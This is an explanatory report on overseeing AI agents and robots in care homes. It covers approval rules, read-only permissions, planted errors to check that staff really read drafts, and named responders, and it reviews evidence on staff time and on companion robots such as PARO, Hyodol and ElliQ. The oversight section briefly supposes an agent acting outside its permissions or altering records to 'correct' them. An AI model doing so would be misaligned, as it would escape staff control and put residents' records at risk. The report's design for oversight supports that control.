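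**Family messages** need approval because nobody can unsend them. An agent can propose a message confirming Sunday's visit, and a worker can approve it in seconds. But a nurse or care worker should phone with bad news, such as a resident's fall, because the family will have questions the agent can't answer. The software should also set the list of recipients in advance, so that Mr Ellis's estranged son doesn't get a message just because his name is in the file.

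**Emergency calls** are the one task here that an agent should do without approval. Mistaking a noise for a cry for help sends a care worker on an unnecessary trip, but waiting for approval may leave someone lying on the floor until staff read the request. Any hourly cap on the agent's messages should exempt these calls.

The agent should be allowed to call for help, but not to cancel an alert, lower its priority or decide that a resident who calls often can wait. In a care home, it should call staff and let them decide whether to send for an ambulance, because they can reach the bedside within minutes and a cry it detects may have come from a television. For a client living alone, it should connect to a call centre staffed by people, as pendant alarms do.

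The home should enforce all these limits through the permissions on the agent's account, as with the read-only access in the staged trial. An agent with full access to a records system could use it in ways that its written instructions forbid. If the agent has read-only access, it can't change a record in a misguided attempt to correct it.

### When approval becomes a habit

Approval protects residents only if staff read what they approve. Requests for approval, like other alerts, are easy to ignore when few of them reveal a problem. If 95% of drafts are correct, a care worker who reads every one will nearly always find that she didn't need to. After a few weeks she may start approving drafts without reading them, particularly at the end of a shift.

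The **override rate**, the share of drafts that staff correct or reject, is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because a low rate could mean that the agent is accurate or that nobody is checking. **Planted errors** help to distinguish the two. The software occasionally inserts a known mistake into a draft, such as "ate all of her lunch" when she ate half, and records whether the worker catches it.

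Suppose a home approves 200 drafts a day and staff correct real errors in 3% of them, or six a day. They also catch 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%. If real errors are about as hard to spot as planted ones, the six corrections are 60% of the total, so the agent makes about ten errors a day and four get into the records.

Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If staff catch 12 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, and between one and eleven errors a day could be getting through. If they caught 60 of 100, that range would narrow to between three and six a day. A home should therefore pool results over several months and across all staff. The numbers will be far too small to rank individual workers, and using them for discipline would teach staff to look for the planted errors instead of reading the notes.

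Planted errors need safeguards of their own:

- Staff should know that the home uses them, though not when.
- If a worker approves one, the software must block the entry immediately and show the correct version.
- Nobody should plant errors in live medicines charts, allergy lists or emergency alerts. For these, staff can practise on a dummy resident's file.

The time staff spend on each approval is also useful to track. Reading a 120-word note takes about half a minute, so if most approvals take two seconds, staff are not reading the notes. Corrections to style should not count as overrides, because a worker can correct punctuation and still miss that the note describes the wrong resident.

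If staff miss many planted errors, telling them to concentrate will probably not help for long. Giving them less to check would be better. The agent could write three lines instead of three paragraphs, or leave a blank for the most important fact, such as how much the resident drank, so the worker has to enter it. If the catch rate stays low, the home should stop using the agent for that task, because staff approval is no longer catching enough of the errors.

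### A named responder on every shift

A message to everyone on duty can easily end up with no one. Each person assumes that a colleague has gone, which is more likely when most alerts are false. Every shift therefore needs one named responder and one named backup, on the rota and on the wall. A reasonable sequence, which each home should adjust to its building, is:

1. The alert goes to the responder's phone.
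2. If she does not accept it within 60 seconds, it goes to the backup as well.
3. If neither accepts it within another two minutes, it goes to everyone on shift and the on-call manager.
4. If nobody records arriving in the room within five minutes of accepting, the alert starts again.

The last step matters because a worker may accept an alert to silence the phone and then get caught up with another resident before responding. Before she starts something she can't leave, such as a two-person lift, she should hand the role to the backup and say so aloud. If only one person works at night, the backup has to be someone outside the home who has agreed to come in, and the home should test how long that person takes to arrive at three in the morning.

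The same gap can arise between AI agents. If a home uses one agent for records and another for scheduling, conflicts between the records and the schedule may go unreported because neither agent has the job of reporting them. For example, the schedule might include a hairdresser's visit for a resident who is in hospital. The home should assign one agent to report such conflicts and name the person who receives the warnings.

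### Reporting incidents

Staff should report near misses as well as injuries. A near miss might be a real alert that nobody answered for ten minutes, a wrong draft that a worker caught, an agent that tried to act outside its permissions, or a night when one sensor went off 20 times. These reports are useful only if they are quick to make, so the form should fit on a phone screen and ask for little more than what happened, who was affected and who responded. The software can fill in the time, its version number, the information it used and the name of anyone who approved the action.

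If an error reached a resident and could have caused serious harm, the person on shift should make the resident safe and then tell the nurse and the manager at once. The manager should save the logs before the supplier changes anything, and inform the supplier and, where appropriate, the family the same day. Local law may also require a report to the regulator. Until the home knows the cause, it should lower the agent's permission level for that task. The exception is emergency calls, which staff should keep running while adding rounds, because removing them could leave residents worse off.

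Somebody also has to read the reports. Japan requires residential care services to set up a committee on improving how they work, with a transition period until 2027, and three-quarters had one by late 2025. Such a committee could spend 15 minutes a week reviewing alerts and agent errors. These reviews may be useful, since 62% of services with monitoring devices said the data had helped them find ways to prevent accidents and near misses.

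However, the people who know most about night alerts are the least likely to be at a daytime meeting. One facility told the ministry that its staff were too busy for everyone to attend. The committee should collect night workers' comments beforehand and tell them what it changed as a result. A worker who reports a faulty sensor three times and hears nothing will probably stop reporting it.

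## Measuring the work saved and the work added

Oversight takes staff time because someone has to test the sensors, read the drafts and review the incident reports. A system can therefore do its task well and still leave staff with more work. This problem arose with robots long before AI agents, and the most detailed account of it comes from one Japanese care home.

### Three robots in one care home

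The anthropologist James Wright did 18 months of fieldwork in Japan between 2016 and 2020 for his book *Robots Won't Save Japan*. He spent seven of those months in a care home in Kanagawa Prefecture that he calls Sakura. He first watched how staff worked without robots, then followed six-week trials of the lifting robot Hug, the robotic seal PARO, and the humanoid Pepper, which helped with recreation.

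Staff rejected Hug, perhaps more firmly than the other two robots, although it had seemed the most likely to succeed. They lifted residents by hand, and more than 80% of staff reported back pain, Wright explains in *Relatives and Robots*, AAGE's published conversation about the book. But they wanted to care with their own hands, and one said that the machine moved people "like a piece of luggage".

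According to Hundt's review of the book, Hug also added a task to every lift, because staff first had to move the robot to the resident. It was too big for some rooms and corridors, where it got in other people's way. It did not suit all body types, and there was less of the joking and gossip that usually went with a transfer.

Marshall (2023), in *Review of Wright, James. Robots Won't Save Japan*, concludes that Pepper and PARO were worth little to residents unless staff joined in. A robot that entertains a group therefore doesn't free the worker who would have entertained it. Staff also had to clean, store, update and move Hug, Pepper and PARO. Wright argues that this work displaced the more skilled parts of care, such as talking with residents. A simple count of minutes wouldn't show that change, because ten minutes of pushing Hug down a corridor counts the same as ten minutes of conversation.

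The home kept none of the robots. According to Allison's review of *Robots Won't Save Japan*, the director's reason was that none had saved enough labour. Staff were open to other technology and already kept records on iPads. The home later adopted robot vacuum cleaners, which did a job staff disliked.

Sakura is one home, and six weeks is hardly long enough for staff to finish learning to use a device. Wright's account is therefore good evidence of the kinds of work robots add, but weak evidence of how much work they add elsewhere.

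Hundt's argument that PARO did better than staff thought rests mainly on one resident with dementia, whom Wright calls Ito. Ito loved animals and spent hours with the robot seal. She wanted to eat with it, took it to her room, and spoke to people less. Some staff thought it was good for her, while others worried that she was retreating into her own world. Hundt suggests that it may have soothed her or given her a polite excuse to leave a noisy room. He cites other research in which residents found PARO calming and sociable.

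Nobody can settle this now, and Hundt admits that his explanations may not apply to any particular resident. But he is right that the book describes Ito's behaviour without giving her own view of it. PARO may have been good for her even if it didn't save labour. Hundt also lists the seal's cost, the extra work for staff and the risk of infection, and he doesn't conclude that homes should buy it.

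### What subsidies reveal about staffing

Data from hundreds of homes give a more favourable picture. Eggleston and colleagues analysed a 2017 survey of 857 Japanese nursing homes, 26% of which had a robot. Comparing these homes directly with the rest would be misleading, because homes with robots were larger, more likely to have a human resources manager, and more likely to be raising wages to keep staff (59%, against 45% of the others). Any of these differences could itself affect staffing.

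The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects which homes get robots but should not affect staffing in any other way. They used the number of robots that each prefecture planned to subsidise, divided by its number of nursing homes. This ratio ranged from zero to 1.16, and homes in prefectures with higher ratios were much more likely to have a robot.

To use invented numbers, suppose that for every 100 homes, prefectures with generous subsidies have 10 more homes with a robot than other prefectures do, and 2.6 fewer that have trouble keeping staff. If the subsidies affected staffing only by putting robots into those 10 homes, the robots must have solved the problem in 2.6 of the 10, a drop of 26 percentage points.

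The table compares the ordinary estimates, which adjust for measured differences between homes, with those based on subsidies. The percentages are the paper's approximations from a logarithmic scale, and the intervals are calculated from its standard errors.

| Outcome in homes with a robot | Ordinary estimate | Estimate using subsidies | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention is a problem | −1.6 points | −25.8 points | −50 to −2 points |
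| Number of care workers | +4% | +28% | +13% to +42% |
| Number of nurses | +7% | +39% | +14% to +63% |
| Care workers on regular contracts | +3% | −8% | −32% to +16% |

The direction of these results is more believable than their size. The average home had 42 care workers, so a 28% increase is about 12 people. That is a lot to attribute to devices that often came with a subsidy of about US$1,000 each. Only about a third of homes reported a retention problem, so a drop of 26 percentage points would nearly eliminate the problem.

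Eggleston and colleagues suggest that the ordinary estimates are too low because homes that struggle to hire are the ones that buy robots. This is plausible, but prefectures with ambitious robot plans may also have helped their care homes in ways not recorded in the data. The researchers did control for other subsidies, and they found that prefectures with and without robot subsidies were otherwise similar.

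The extra staff were all on non-regular contracts, which are often part-time. If a home replaces one full-time worker with two half-time workers, its headcount rises but its staff hours do not. The survey did not record hours, so it cannot show whether robots saved any work.

The same three senior researchers later followed homes over time in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024; published in a journal in 2025), using surveys from 2020 and 2022. Comparing a home with its own past removes the effect of differences between homes that stay constant, such as a manager who has always been good, but it can't separate changes that happen together, such as when a new manager buys sensors and also improves the rota.

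Their estimates are much smaller. In a summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, they report that doubling the number of monitoring robots, from an average of 7.7 per home, was associated with 3% more care staff, or about 1.2 people. Staff turnover fell as homes added robots. Homes also used restraints less and had fewer pressure ulcers, particularly when they added monitoring robots.

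However, homes that added mobility robots, which help residents with physical activities such as walking, had more falls. Lee and colleagues suggest that vulnerable residents got into difficulty while trying to use the new devices. Residents may instead have fallen more because they were walking more, a risk some would accept. To tell which explanation is right, a home would need to record walking time and injuries as well as falls. A study that timed only the walk to lunch would also miss the work that falls create, since someone has to help the resident up, a nurse has to examine her and somebody has to phone the family.

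### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

Wright and the economists mostly studied different machines. None of the robots at Sakura was a monitoring device. In the 2017 survey, 15% of homes had monitoring robots, 8% had transfer aids and 3% had communication robots. An average across all robots is therefore weak evidence about the effects of Hug or PARO.

The studies also covered different homes. The survey counted homes as adopters if they had acquired robots, and those homes tended to have more active managers. A home that borrowed three robots and sent them back, as Sakura did, would probably count as a home without robots, so its bad experience would not lower the average for adopters.

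Finally, a device can help a home keep staff without saving them time. A lifting robot could make every transfer slower and still be the reason a worker with a bad back stays. A bed sensor might save no time but make a night shift less frightening. The evidence is therefore compatible with some devices helping homes keep staff while others, or even the same ones, add to the daily work. Somebody has to time the work to find out whether a device adds to it or reduces it.

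### What happened when homes looked at the minutes

For *Robotic devices and ICT in long-term care in Japan*, Vogt and König (2021) visited four facilities in 2019 and interviewed their managers, as well as researchers from a large care company. They concluded that information technology saved more time than robots did. One facility had given up its motorised suits because even a trained worker needed at least 30 minutes and a colleague's help to put one on. If the colleague stays throughout, putting on the suit takes at least 60 staff-minutes, as much as ten three-minute lifts by two people.

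Another facility had a bed whose side turns into a wheelchair, so that nobody has to lift the resident. Its surface was slippery, so care workers had to hold residents to stop them sliding. The workers put a blanket over the surface, but the blanket could catch in the mechanism.

Digital records added less hidden work and had at least one hidden benefit. Foreign care workers found it easier to type Japanese than to write it by hand, and their Japanese colleagues no longer had to correct their notes. A study that timed only the person writing the note would have missed the time their colleagues saved. But Vogt and König relied on managers' accounts and did not time the work.

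Kanagawa Prefecture has tried to measure the work that care technology saves and adds. Kanagawa University of Human Services (2025) analysed data from homes that tried monitoring devices, transfer aids, headsets or communication robots. A consultancy helping the homes collected the data for about a month before installation and a month and a half afterwards.

With monitoring devices, average direct care time fell from 555 to 500 minutes and indirect work from 886 to 776, while breaks rose from 366 to 433. The times before installation add up to about 30 hours, so they cannot be for one worker's shift. Work fell by 164 minutes but breaks rose by only 67, which leaves 97 minutes unaccounted for. Staff may have recorded less of their time in the second period, or the home may have had fewer people on duty.

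The estimates were smaller when the analysts compared the same workers before and after. Direct care fell by 4.4 minutes and indirect work by 9.2 minutes, and both changes were statistically significant. Breaks rose by 30 minutes, but this could have been due to chance. The number of room visits did not clearly change, although workers seemed to make fewer routine checks and more visits to help people who were getting up or needed the toilet.

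Staff reported less back pain with transfer aids, rating it 2.6 out of 5 before and 2.2 after, a benefit that timing their work would not show. Their stress scores rose slightly, though this could have been chance. The headset results cast doubt on the data, because workers took fewer steps while the distance they walked almost doubled. The analysts suspected outliers.

The university acknowledges that without comparison homes, it can't tell whether the devices or something else caused the changes. Most of the Japanese evidence is also short-term. The Japan Research Institute's (2025) review of earlier studies for a government agency found that trials of monitoring devices in care facilities measured the effects only two or three months after adoption. The wording of staff questionnaires also differed between trials, and none tested whether staff stayed longer in their jobs.

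### Two calculations of net staff time

Net staff time is the time a system saves staff minus the time they spend on the work it adds. The unit is the staff-minute, so two people working together for three minutes use six. The result depends heavily on what staff would have done without the system.

Suppose a home has two residents who each need lifting eight times a day, the number Marshall gives for Sakura. Two workers take three minutes for each lift, so the 16 lifts use 96 staff-minutes. With a device, one worker takes five minutes per lift, or 80 minutes. Fetching, charging and cleaning the device takes another 15 minutes a day, which brings the total to 95 and saves the home one staff-minute a day.

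If one worker could have done each lift alone in three minutes, manual lifting would take 48 minutes and the device would add 47. A supplier will naturally compare the device with two workers, which is right for a resident who needs two people but not for one who needs only a steadying arm. A home should not make workers lift alone to save time, since protecting their backs may be the main reason to buy the device.

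Each lift with the device saves one staff-minute, so the home needs more than 15 lifts a day to make up for the time spent on upkeep. Waiting can matter even more than the number of lifts. If the first worker usually waits two minutes for a colleague to arrive, manual lifting takes 128 staff-minutes and the device saves 33. An observer who starts the clock when both workers are in the room would miss the wait.

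The second calculation is for an AI assistant that drafts care notes. Without the assistant, writing 30 notes a day at five minutes each takes 150 minutes. With it, reviewing 30 drafts at two minutes each takes 60 minutes, rewriting three bad ones at six minutes each takes 18 minutes, and setup takes 10 minutes. The total is 88 minutes, so the home saves 62 minutes a day, or 41%.

| Change to the second calculation | Minutes with AI | Minutes saved |
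|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 62 |
| Staff rewrite 10 drafts a day | 130 | 20 |
| Each review takes four minutes | 148 | 2 |
| Each review takes ten seconds | 33 | 117 |

Staff would have to rewrite 14 of the 30 drafts before the saving disappeared. The saving is more sensitive to the time each review takes than to the error rate. The last row looks best because it assumes ten-second reviews, which are too short to check a care note. If a home counts only minutes, the assistant will therefore look best when staff have stopped reading its drafts, which is a good reason to report the saving together with the share of planted errors that staff catch.

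### How much time AI notes save in practice

Several evaluations from 2025 and 2026 can be used to check the second calculation. Three took place in long-term care. *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation* (Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) studied nurses who dictated notes into a phone in 14 German care homes. The Finnish Institute of Occupational Health (2026) studied a similar system in nursing homes. *Speaking Of Value* (Dantuma, van Hoesel and colleagues, 2026) compared dictation with typing in the Netherlands.

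English councils have tested Magic Notes, which records social workers' conversations and drafts notes and assessments from them. The children's charity Coram (2025) published results from a pilot in Kingston. Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool* describes another pilot.

| Evaluation | Time saved | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Schwabe and colleagues | 15 minutes per morning shift, or 28% | Observers timed 52 nurses before and after |
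| Finnish Institute of Occupational Health | 24 minutes per employee per day, from 45 to 21 | Data from the system |
| Dantuma and colleagues | 59 seconds a report on a laptop, 88 on a phone | 35 people reported on videos of care |
| Coram, on Kingston | Notes and assessments 50–60% faster | Council pilot |
| Somerset Council | About 11 hours a week | Practitioners' own reports |

The 41% in the example is within the range of these results, so it is a reasonable planning figure. But the German study is the best guide for a care home, and its figure is lower. Its observers followed nurses for whole shifts, 770 hours in all, and counted walking to the office, waiting for a computer, logging in and reviewing entries, which a comparison of typing speeds leaves out. The 95% interval for the saving was 8 to 22 minutes.

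The study had no control group, and the observers worked for the company that makes the assistant, although researchers at the Charité hospital in Berlin trained them. The second observation came about eight weeks after installation, so the study can't show whether the saving lasted.

Before the study, the researchers surveyed 55 nurses who already used the assistant, and those who reported typical savings estimated an average of about 23 minutes a shift. The observed saving was a third lower. The comparison is rough because the nurses were different, but it suggests caution about savings that staff estimate themselves. Somerset's figures are harder to believe, because the council also reported that weekly administration fell by 46%. If that is the same 11-hour saving, practitioners had been spending about 24 hours a week on administration.

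Care workers will probably save less time than nurses or social workers because they write less. Qian and colleagues found that care workers spent 11 to 20 minutes a shift on writing, so a 28% reduction would save them three to six minutes.

### Errors and where the saved time went

The evaluations measured time much more carefully than errors. In the Dutch experiment, usually fewer than 5% of words were wrong, which can still mean five wrong words in a 120-word note. The Finnish researchers found that notes were at least as good as those typed on a computer. In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues gave a note-writing tool to four South Korean social workers who visit older people at home. The workers said it picked up information they had missed, and they found errors to correct, but a two-week trial with four people cannot establish an error rate.

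The most worrying reports come from English social care. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers and managers about AI transcription. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records. Fixing such a mistake could take far more time than the tool saved on the note, because a social worker would have to contact the person, tell colleagues and correct every document it had been copied into.

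Most councils' evaluations of AI scribes focused on time saved or the number of cases handled, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* notes the Ada Lovelace Institute's finding that social workers take full responsibility for the AI-generated text but differ widely in how reliable they think it is, so some will check it much more thoroughly than others. Newcastle City Council requires practitioners to review and correct the transcript before pasting anything into the record. An evaluation should count that review as work, even though it happens outside the records system.

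The Local Government Association's *Kingston Council* acknowledges that Kingston's tool worked less well for people with low verbal skills or limited mental capacity. Savings from a pilot with talkative clients may therefore not carry over to residents with dementia.

The time saved can go to residents, staff or the budget, and its use varied between the evaluations. Finnish nurses said they had more time for things like taking residents outdoors. Dutch care workers wrote fewer reports after their shifts ended, so they probably benefited in part by going home on time. Kingston described its savings as money for prevention services, which may be a good use but does not give the same social workers more time with their clients. The German observers timed only documentation, so they did not record how the nurses used the 15 minutes saved.

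Saving time on notes did not reliably make the job feel easier. Dantuma and colleagues surveyed 293 people and found no link between how long someone had used dictation and how much work pressure they felt. Schwabe and colleagues found no significant change in workplace satisfaction. Staff may have filled the saved time with other tasks, or 15 minutes may be too little to notice on a shift where the main problem is that two residents need help at once.

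### How to run a time study

A care home can measure net staff time without a research team, but it has to start measuring before the system arrives. The usual mistake is to time only the person who uses the system. That misses work shifted to others, as when an AI assistant drafts a vague note in seconds and a nurse then spends ten minutes finding out what it means.

1. **List everyone whose work could change.** For an AI notetaker, this includes care workers on all shifts, nurses, the manager, whoever fixes login problems, and families. Staff from the supplier also count during a trial, because the home will have to do their work after they leave.

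2. **Agree on the tasks to time.** The German study's list is a good starting point. A home should add correcting drafts, answering colleagues' questions about notes, charging devices and explaining the system to residents. Staff should also record what they do with any spare time.

3. **Measure for two weeks before installation and two weeks afterwards, starting in week eight.** By then most people will have learned the system. A further two weeks after six months will show whether the saving lasted and whether staff have started to skip the checks.

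4. **Use a comparison floor.** Another floor should keep its old routine until the study ends. Suppose that note-writing falls from 150 to 88 minutes on the AI floor and from 150 to 140 on the other, perhaps because a difficult resident moved out. The best estimate of the AI's effect is then 52 minutes a day, compared with 62 without the second floor.

5. **Choose observers who do not work for the supplier.** They should cover some nights and weekends. At night, when following a worker into bedrooms would disturb people, her phone can vibrate at random times and ask her to tap what she is doing. If 10% of the taps are for records, records take up about 10% of her shift.

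6. **Ask a few families to keep a diary for a week.** They should note calls, messages, corrections and time spent setting up devices. This matters even more for clients at home, where a relative may be the only person who can restart a frozen tablet.

The results should go in one table, with a row for each group. The figures below are invented and extend the earlier example of 30 notes a day.

| Group | Change in minutes a day | Reason |
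|---|---|---|
| Care workers | −72 | They review and correct drafts instead of writing notes |
| Shift leader | +10 | Sets up the system |
| Nurses | +15 | Follow up unclear notes |
| Night staff | +12 | Read longer handovers |
| **Net change for staff** | **−35** | |
| Families | +20 | Answer automatic requests to confirm details |

The home saves time, but only about half as much as the care workers' row shows. Families should have their own row because they are unpaid and not staff. If the home left families out, it could improve its figures by sending them more requests.

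Small studies can also miss small savings. Suppose the time spent on notes typically varies by 20 minutes from one shift to the next, and observers time 20 shifts before and 20 after. The estimated change would have a margin of error of about 12 minutes either way, so the study could detect a saving of half an hour but not one of five minutes. A home that finds no clear change should also report the margin of error, because the system may still have saved or added a little work.

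Managers should decide before the study how to use any time saved, and tell staff what they decide. Saving thirty-five minutes a day across ten staff gives each less than four minutes, which is not enough to remove anyone from the rota. The time could still give one resident a daily walk if the shift leader schedules it and names someone to accompany the resident.

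## Measuring whether residents are better off

To find out whether a companion robot makes a resident better off, someone has to measure her mood or behaviour and estimate what it would have been without the robot. A time study can't show this, because if the robot keeps her occupied for an hour, it frees up the same amount of staff time whether she enjoys the robot or worries about it.

Researchers make that estimate with a control group, and what a study can show depends on what that group receives. The table lists the main comparisons in research on companions, roughly from most to least informative.

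| Comparison | What could explain a difference | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The same object, switched off | Its movement, sound and responses | Whether either version is better than nothing |
| Visits from a person | Something about the device beyond company | Whether a soft toy or a familiar person would do as well |
| Usual care | The device, its novelty, or the attention of whoever brings it | Which of these mattered |
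| Fewer sessions with the device | The extra sessions, or the expectations of the people rating them | Whether any sessions are better than none |
| The same people beforehand | The device, the season, other services, or chance | Whether the device did anything |

### What PARO adds to a soft toy

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) used two of these comparisons at once. The trial randomly assigned 28 Australian care homes, with 415 residents who had dementia, to three groups. One group got PARO, the robotic seal, another got an identical seal with its robotics disabled, and the third got usual care. The trial assigned whole homes because residents of the same home might otherwise have come across each other's seals.

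For ten weeks, a research assistant gave residents the seal three afternoons a week, with the same introduction each time, and collected it after 15 minutes. The researchers filmed residents before and during some sessions and timed their visible emotions, agitation and attention. The table gives the effect sizes after ten weeks. An effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Moyle and colleagues treat 0.2 as small, 0.6 as medium and 0.8 as large.

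| Outcome | PARO and disabled seal | PARO and usual care | Disabled seal and usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 0.61 more | | |
| Talking | 0.29 more | | |
| Pleasure | No clear difference | 0.20 more | No clear difference |
| Neutral expression | No clear difference | 0.18 less | 0.20 less |
| Agitation on video | No clear difference | 0.12 less | No clear difference |
| Agitation rated by staff | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

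PARO held residents' attention much better than the disabled seal, but people look at things that move, and looking is not in itself a benefit. On mood and agitation, PARO did better than usual care but not clearly better than the disabled seal. The estimates suggest that the disabled seal alone accounted for about 60% of PARO's advantage over usual care in agitation and 30% in pleasure. Both shares are very uncertain, so PARO may still have a modest advantage over the disabled seal that the trial was too small to detect.

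PARO's effect on pleasure, compared with usual care, also faded from 0.78 in the first week to 0.35 in the tenth, and little remained five weeks after the sessions ended. Residents with PARO showed more anger than those in usual care in weeks one and five. In the videos, a few were angry because the seal had interrupted them, other residents kept handling it, or someone took it away.

The measurements had weaknesses too. Each research assistant coded videos from only one group, so a generous coder could have made a whole group look happier, although agreement between coders was very high. Care staff rated agitation over the previous two weeks, but provided usable forms for only about half of the residents. Their ratings showed no difference, which may be because 15 minutes with a robot seal does little for the rest of the day, or because there were too few usable forms to detect an effect.

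Moyle and colleagues concluded that a soft toy is a reasonable choice when money is short, and that PARO should not replace staff time. The robot researcher Elizabeth Broadbent put PARO's price at around $3,000 to $5,000 in an interview for Demaitre's *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics' ElliQ provides companionship* (2024). For the price of one PARO, a home could try soft toys with many residents, and then consider a robot for those who seem to want more from the toy.

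How much a resident benefits may also depend on how severe their symptoms are. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, a research review, describes an analysis in which residents with milder impairment and less agitation gained more from PARO. The researchers recommended it only for people with low to moderate agitation, although care homes may be most tempted to use it with the residents who are hardest to calm.

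### Comparing PARO with a visitor, or with less PARO

PARO's advantage over usual care could come from the person who brings it. Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in a hospital trial, reported in *PARO Robot Interaction Decreases Pain and Agitation Scores in Hospitalized Older Adults*. They gave 45 patients with dementia or delirium two one-hour sessions with PARO, while another 42 patients spent the same time with a research assistant.

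Both groups began with agitation scores of just over 9. After 20 minutes, the average was 3.9 with PARO and 7.0 with the assistant. The PARO group's average remained lower for the rest of the hour, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Pain scores were lower with PARO at 20 and 60 minutes on the first day, but neither benefit lasted through the second day.

PARO therefore seems to calm some patients faster than a stranger does. That could be useful during a blood test, but it is little evidence of how living with the robot for months would affect them. The trial also can't show how PARO compares with a soft toy or a patient's daughter. The researchers made about a dozen comparisons, so one of the weaker results could easily be due to chance.

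*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned six Japanese group homes to put the robot seal on a common-room table for an hour, either once or three times a week, for a month. Four or five residents shared each seal, and staff encouraged them to play with it but otherwise did not get involved. The analysis covered 85 residents with dementia.

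Staff rated 12 kinds of symptom, such as anxiety, irritability and wandering, for severity (maximum total 36) and for how much each burdened them (maximum total 60).

| Average rating | Once a week, before and after | Three times a week, before and after | Difference in change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of symptoms | 8.5 → 8.8 | 5.4 → 3.7 | −2.0 (−4.1 to 0.2) |
| Burden on staff | 9.5 → 10.0 | 5.8 → 3.0 | −3.3 (−6.3 to −0.3) |

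Staff reported a clearly lower burden after the extra sessions. The difference in residents' symptoms was not statistically significant. Inoue and colleagues call that difference clinically meaningful and attribute the lack of significance to the small sample, because the pandemic stopped the trial at 92 of the planned 147 participants. A trial with 92 participants had only a 59% chance of detecting an effect as large as they expected. A larger trial might have confirmed the benefit, but it might also have produced a smaller estimate.

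Three other problems make the result hard to interpret. The residents with more sessions had milder symptoms to begin with. The chief care workers who recorded the ratings knew how often residents had sessions with the robot seal, and may have expected more improvement from three sessions a week than from one. And because every home had PARO, the trial can't show whether one session a week was better than none.

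### What the pooled trials show

Several reviews combine trials like these. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* (Lu, Lan and colleagues, 2021) pooled three trials with 214 people and found that robot pets reduced agitation by 0.37 standard deviations (95% interval 0.10 to 0.64). With an effect of that size, about 64% of the control group would be more agitated than the average person with a robot. The pooled effect on quality of life was not statistically significant.

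*How do "robopets" impact the health and well-being of residents* gives a similar figure for agitation, 0.32, from two trials of PARO. It also pools four trials on depression and finds essentially no effect. The estimate is 0.09 toward more depression, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.39. Lu and colleagues found larger reductions in depression in trials with longer sessions, but that analysis included only four trials.

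The agitation figures are probably too favourable. Moyle and colleagues' Australian trial alone assigned 275 residents to PARO or usual care, so the pooled sample of 214 must leave some of them out, most likely the half without usable staff forms. Lu and colleagues also list that trial as improving staff-rated agitation, though Moyle and colleagues found no difference on that scale. The pooled trials mostly compared PARO with usual care, so they can't show whether the robot works better than a soft toy.

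Newer studies have found much the same. Jin, Shin and Kim's *Effects of Social Care Robots on Depression and Psychosocial Well-being* reviews 24 studies published between January 2022 and August 2025, without calculating a pooled effect. It reports short-term reductions in depressive symptoms, but the effects diminished over time in several of the studies. It concludes that robots work best alongside care from people.

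### Hyodol's gains without a control group

Results for the talking doll Hyodol look better, but the comparison is weaker. *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) followed 278 people in rural and medically underserved parts of South Korea. Their average age was 81, and 93% lived alone. After about six months with the doll, their average depression score fell from 6.7 to 5.1 out of 15, and the number at high risk of depression fell from 92 to 51. Loneliness fell from 44.0 to 41.3 on a scale from 20 to 80, and people took their medicines more reliably.

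Everyone in the study had a doll, so we can't tell how much of the improvement would have happened without one. The first surveys ran from December to March and the second from July to November, and many people feel better in summer. Participants also began receiving home-care visits at about the same time as the doll, and they had video interviews and mood counselling, some of them with a psychiatrist. The study included only people who had agreed to remote mental healthcare, and people often accept help when they are feeling low and would have improved anyway. The company that makes Hyodol supported the project.

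The 21 users who started the most conversations with the Hyodol doll improved by 4.7 points on average, compared with 1.0 for the 22 who started the fewest. Talking to the doll may have lifted their mood, but people also tend to talk more as their mood improves. Depression did not clearly improve among the 14 participants whom clinicians diagnosed with significant depressive symptoms, and their average on one of the two scales got slightly worse.

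*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes another analysis of Hyodol users, which divided them into three types by how they used the doll. Loneliness and depression fell in some groups, but the changes were not statistically significant. Splitting users into groups makes real effects harder to detect, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. Their results may also differ because Jung and colleagues' participants received so much other help.

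The six-month result also can't show that a benefit lasted, because Jung and colleagues measured people only at the beginning and the end. The improvement could have appeared in the first week or the last. In Yoo and colleagues' earlier study, most users largely stopped interacting with Hyodol within three weeks. If the same happened here, the home-care visits would be a more likely explanation for gains at six months.

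### Where ElliQ's 95% came from

The best-known claim about a companion robot appears in *NYSOFA's Rollout of AI Companion Robot ElliQ Shows 95% Reduction in Loneliness*. New York State's Office for the Aging and the maker of ElliQ, a tabletop companion, published the announcement in August 2023. A 95% reduction sounds as though loneliness had almost disappeared. On the scale in the Hyodol study, the average score would fall from 44 to about 21, and the lowest possible score is 20.

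The Star's *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* (2024) cites a report from the Office for the Aging, which said that 95% of users called the robot "helpful in reducing loneliness and improving well-being". That figure is the share of users who said the robot helped, and someone can truthfully say that and still be very lonely.

Broadbent and colleagues explain in their paper that the sample was 107 people who had had ElliQ for at least 30 days. Fortune (2023) reported the following month that just over 300 New Yorkers had received the robot, out of a planned 834, so the sample was about a third of recipients. It excluded anyone who returned the robot within a month, and neither the announcement nor the paper gives the number of dropouts.

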